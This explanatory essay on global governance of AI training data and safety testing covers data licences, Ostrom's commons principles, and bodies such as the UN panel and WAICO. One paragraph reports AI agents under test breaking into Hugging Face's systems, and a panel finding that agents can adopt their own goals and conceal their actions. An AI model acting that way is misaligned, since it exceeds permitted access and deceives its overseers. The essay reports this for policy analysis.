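People who supply data can set terms before handing it over. Speech recordings are a good example, because developers want them and few exist for small languages.

The non-profit Mozilla started Common Voice in 2017. Volunteers read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings, and the project releases the collection under an open licence, giving up its copyright so that anyone may use it for any purpose. A student in Kigali and a trillion-dollar company get the same files on the same terms. Volunteers exercise control mainly before the release, when they decide whether to contribute and which sentences to collect.

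The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria helped to write, sets different terms for richer users. People in developing countries can use the data much as they would under an ordinary open licence, while companies from rich countries have to agree on something to give back, such as money or training. Data under this licence are not fully open, since the terms depend on the user. The licence also has to cover borderline cases, such as an American company with an office in Nairobi.

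Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, works much like a data trust, in which an organisation holds data on behalf of the people it came from. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days, and it used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. Te Hiku describes its role as guardianship. It decides case by case who may use the recordings, expects Māori to benefit, and has refused to sell them to large technology companies.

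But Te Hiku controls only its own collection of Māori recordings. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recogniser, released in 2022, on audio from the internet that included 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku objected publicly but had no power over recordings that were already online.

A funder can also set the terms before a community has the chance. The Lacuna Fund, for instance, requires the projects it pays for to make their data open. That makes sense for a charity that wants its money to help as many people as possible, but a community that would prefer guardianship has to find funding elsewhere.

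### Ostrom's rules for pastures and fisheries

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how villagers, fishers and farmers maintain shared resources without selling them off or leaving them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom drew eight principles from the arrangements that had lasted. These principles were meant for resources that people can use up, so some fit data badly.

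| Principle | In a fishery | For data that use does not deplete |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only members may fish | Not needed to prevent overuse, but can protect privacy or bargaining power |
| Rules that suit local conditions and link what people take to what they give | Catch limits follow the stock of fish | Limits on taking do not fit, but asking more from those who gain more does |
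| Those affected can change the rules | Fishers vote on the season | Fits |
| Monitoring | Members watch each other's boats | Fits, but copying is hard to see |
| Penalties that start small | A warning, then a fine | Fits while the owner controls access, but nobody can take back a copied file |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A village meeting | Fits |
| Governments respect the group's rules | The state recognises the cooperative | Fits |
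| Small groups nested in larger ones | Harbours join a regional council | Fits |

Two of Ostrom's principles, keeping outsiders out to protect the resource and rationing what members take, do not work for most data because using it does not deplete it. The supply of new contributions can still run out, because volunteers may stop recording if they feel that others are exploiting them. The remaining principles help to keep people contributing.

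Judged by these principles, Common Voice does well on local effort, since each language community gathers and checks its own recordings, but Mozilla chose the licence. The Pretoria licence links what users give to what they can afford. It is weak on monitoring and disputes, because a small research group would have to discover that a foreign company had trained on its data and then sue. Te Hiku does best on letting those affected shape the rules, since it belongs to the region's Māori tribes. It can also refuse a user without going to court. GISAID, the virus database, handled penalties and disputes badly. Scientists lost access without a clear explanation and soon wanted a different database.

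Secret safety tests are an exception because use depletes them. Suppose an institute has 1,000 unpublished questions and sends a different 100 to a developer's computers in each trial. The developer could keep copies, so after ten trials none of the questions would be reliably secret. The institute therefore has to ration the questions or run the tests in a sealed system that prevents copying. Ostrom's rules on boundaries and limits fit such tests better than they fit the rainfall record.

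### Which bodies could make the rules?

No existing international body can order a country to share its data or a developer to share its safety research. The main candidates differ in whom they include and what they have done so far.

| Body | Members | Powers | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Assesses evidence without recommending policies | A preliminary report and a brief on one incident |
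| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states, with companies and others attending | Discussion only | One two-day session, with another due in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding countries | Training, joint projects and common standards | A founding agreement, which China has ratified |
| Network of national institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Testing, and guidance that nobody has to follow | Three joint exercises and a testing guide |

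The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's main worry is that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence, but governments ignore assessments that take no account of politics.

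The panel has shown it can work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a full brief on the incident on 21 September. It concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, and that stopping this incident does not guarantee control of more capable agents. Such a brief is a public good in the strict sense because a government without an AI institute can use it for free.

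The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most others put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. So far, the General Assembly has authorised only one more session. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that António Guterres's successor as Secretary-General could neglect the Dialogue but could not abolish it alone. The risk of neglect is one reason Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues call the choice of successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026).

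### China's new organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has its headquarters in Shanghai and is independent of the UN. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). More countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, Xinhua quoted a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was still working to get it running.

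WAICO's priority is training, technical cooperation and joint research for developing countries, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Yicai adds that membership will place no unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. That makes joining easy, but it also makes WAICO unlikely to force a careless developer to apply a safety finding. RCC, a body that links the communications agencies of former Soviet states, lists common technical standards and support for open-source AI among WAICO's functions.

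Tanner and colleagues describe a meeting at which Western experts said WAICO was more an exercise in appearances than a set of clear commitments, and had few African participants. The criticism about African participation looks wrong, since *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) counts ten African countries among the first 29. The criticism about commitments is harder to dismiss while the organisation is not running, although China has made some specific promises of its own. Caixin Global reports that China will offer 5,000 training places to developing countries over five years and install its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries.

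The recipients want to avoid depending on any one supplier. For *Token diplomacy*, Capelouto (2026) spoke to the head of Tanzania's technology commission, who is developing a national AI model that start-ups can build with either Chinese or American models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM machine. A US State Department spokesperson warned Capelouto that Chinese partnerships lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure. But in June 2026, American export controls on two of Anthropic's models abruptly disrupted foreign companies and governments that used them.

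Open weights protect against that, because nobody can withdraw a copy that Tanzania has already downloaded. But they don't give Tanzania control over the next version, which a Chinese company may keep closed. Tanzania also can't check what data the model was trained on if the developer hasn't disclosed it.

### A network without a centre

Another option is to give no single body control. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) proposes building expert institutes in many countries and connecting them through common standards. After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, network operators set up response teams in different countries and industries rather than a world authority for computer security. In 1990, some of these teams founded FIRST, a forum where teams still exchange warnings.

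Komaitis argues that a researcher in Nairobi may notice risks that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. But while an internet operator can inspect its own network, the strongest AI models are on a few companies' computers, so Komaitis also wants controlled access to models for institutes that prove they can keep secrets. The Kenyan case suggests adding a rule on who sets the scoring, because without one, two or three members can make most of the decisions even in a large network.

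### The data framework that governments left out

In 2024 the UN's expert advisory body proposed a more ambitious plan, a global framework for AI training data that a UN agency such as the Commission on International Trade Law would begin to draft. The framework would set common standards for recording where training data came from and how developers used them, and would promote the data trusts and model agreements described earlier. Te Hiku could have used such records to find out whose recordings Whisper was trained on, which it could not learn from any licence on its own collection.

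Governments adopted the advisory body's proposals for a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact that September, but not its proposal for a data framework. Instead, they asked a UN commission on science and technology to form a working group on data governance in general, which is due to deliver non-binding recommendations by the end of the General Assembly's 2026–27 session. The panel and dialogue were easier to accept because they only require governments to listen and talk. Rules on training data would have affected health and genetic data, which the United States, China and the European Union each restrict differently.

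### Should the most able countries go first?

Small groups can agree faster. Suppose every member must accept a text and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so. Ten members all accept with a probability of:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 14% for WAICO's 38 founders and about one in 20,000 for the UN's 193 members. In practice, negotiators revise the text until members accept it, but each change may weaken it. A small group can also handle dangerous test questions and unreleased models, which developers will not show to 193 governments. Chatham House favours coalitions that work on shared problems, such as detecting deepfakes, with the UN connecting the coalitions. At the Geneva dialogue, Costa Rica suggested starting with shared terms, compatible incident reports and multilingual test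 methods by 2027.

Supporters of wide membership answer that the first members write the rules that later members must follow. In the agent exercise, for example, the leaders' scoring tools worked worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A small group also leaves out many of the countries where people will use AI and where accidents could happen. At WAICO's launch, Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). In November he repeated his call for a global framework for managing AI risks and asked governments to create it by next year (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)).

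Taking part in a forum gives a country little control if the forum has no power. All 193 UN members could attend the Global Dialogue, but it cannot bind any of them. Kenya probably influenced AI testing more by writing ten tasks for a group of nine than it could have through two days of speeches.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows how a smaller group can grow. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987. China and India stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs, and every UN member has since joined. The founders also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and gave poorer members more time to comply. Copying this for AI would be harder because a developer that holds back an unsafe model may have nothing to sell in its place, whereas chemical companies could sell substitutes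 for the banned gases.

Shared datasets should start with wide membership, because the missing records are in the countries that a small group would leave out, and those countries will share more readily under rules they helped to write. Tests of secret models have to start with a small group, since only a few governments can run them and developers trust even fewer. That group can limit the harm of excluding others by publishing its conditions for joining, setting aside money for members that cannot afford the computers, and letting each new member set the scoring for its own languages.
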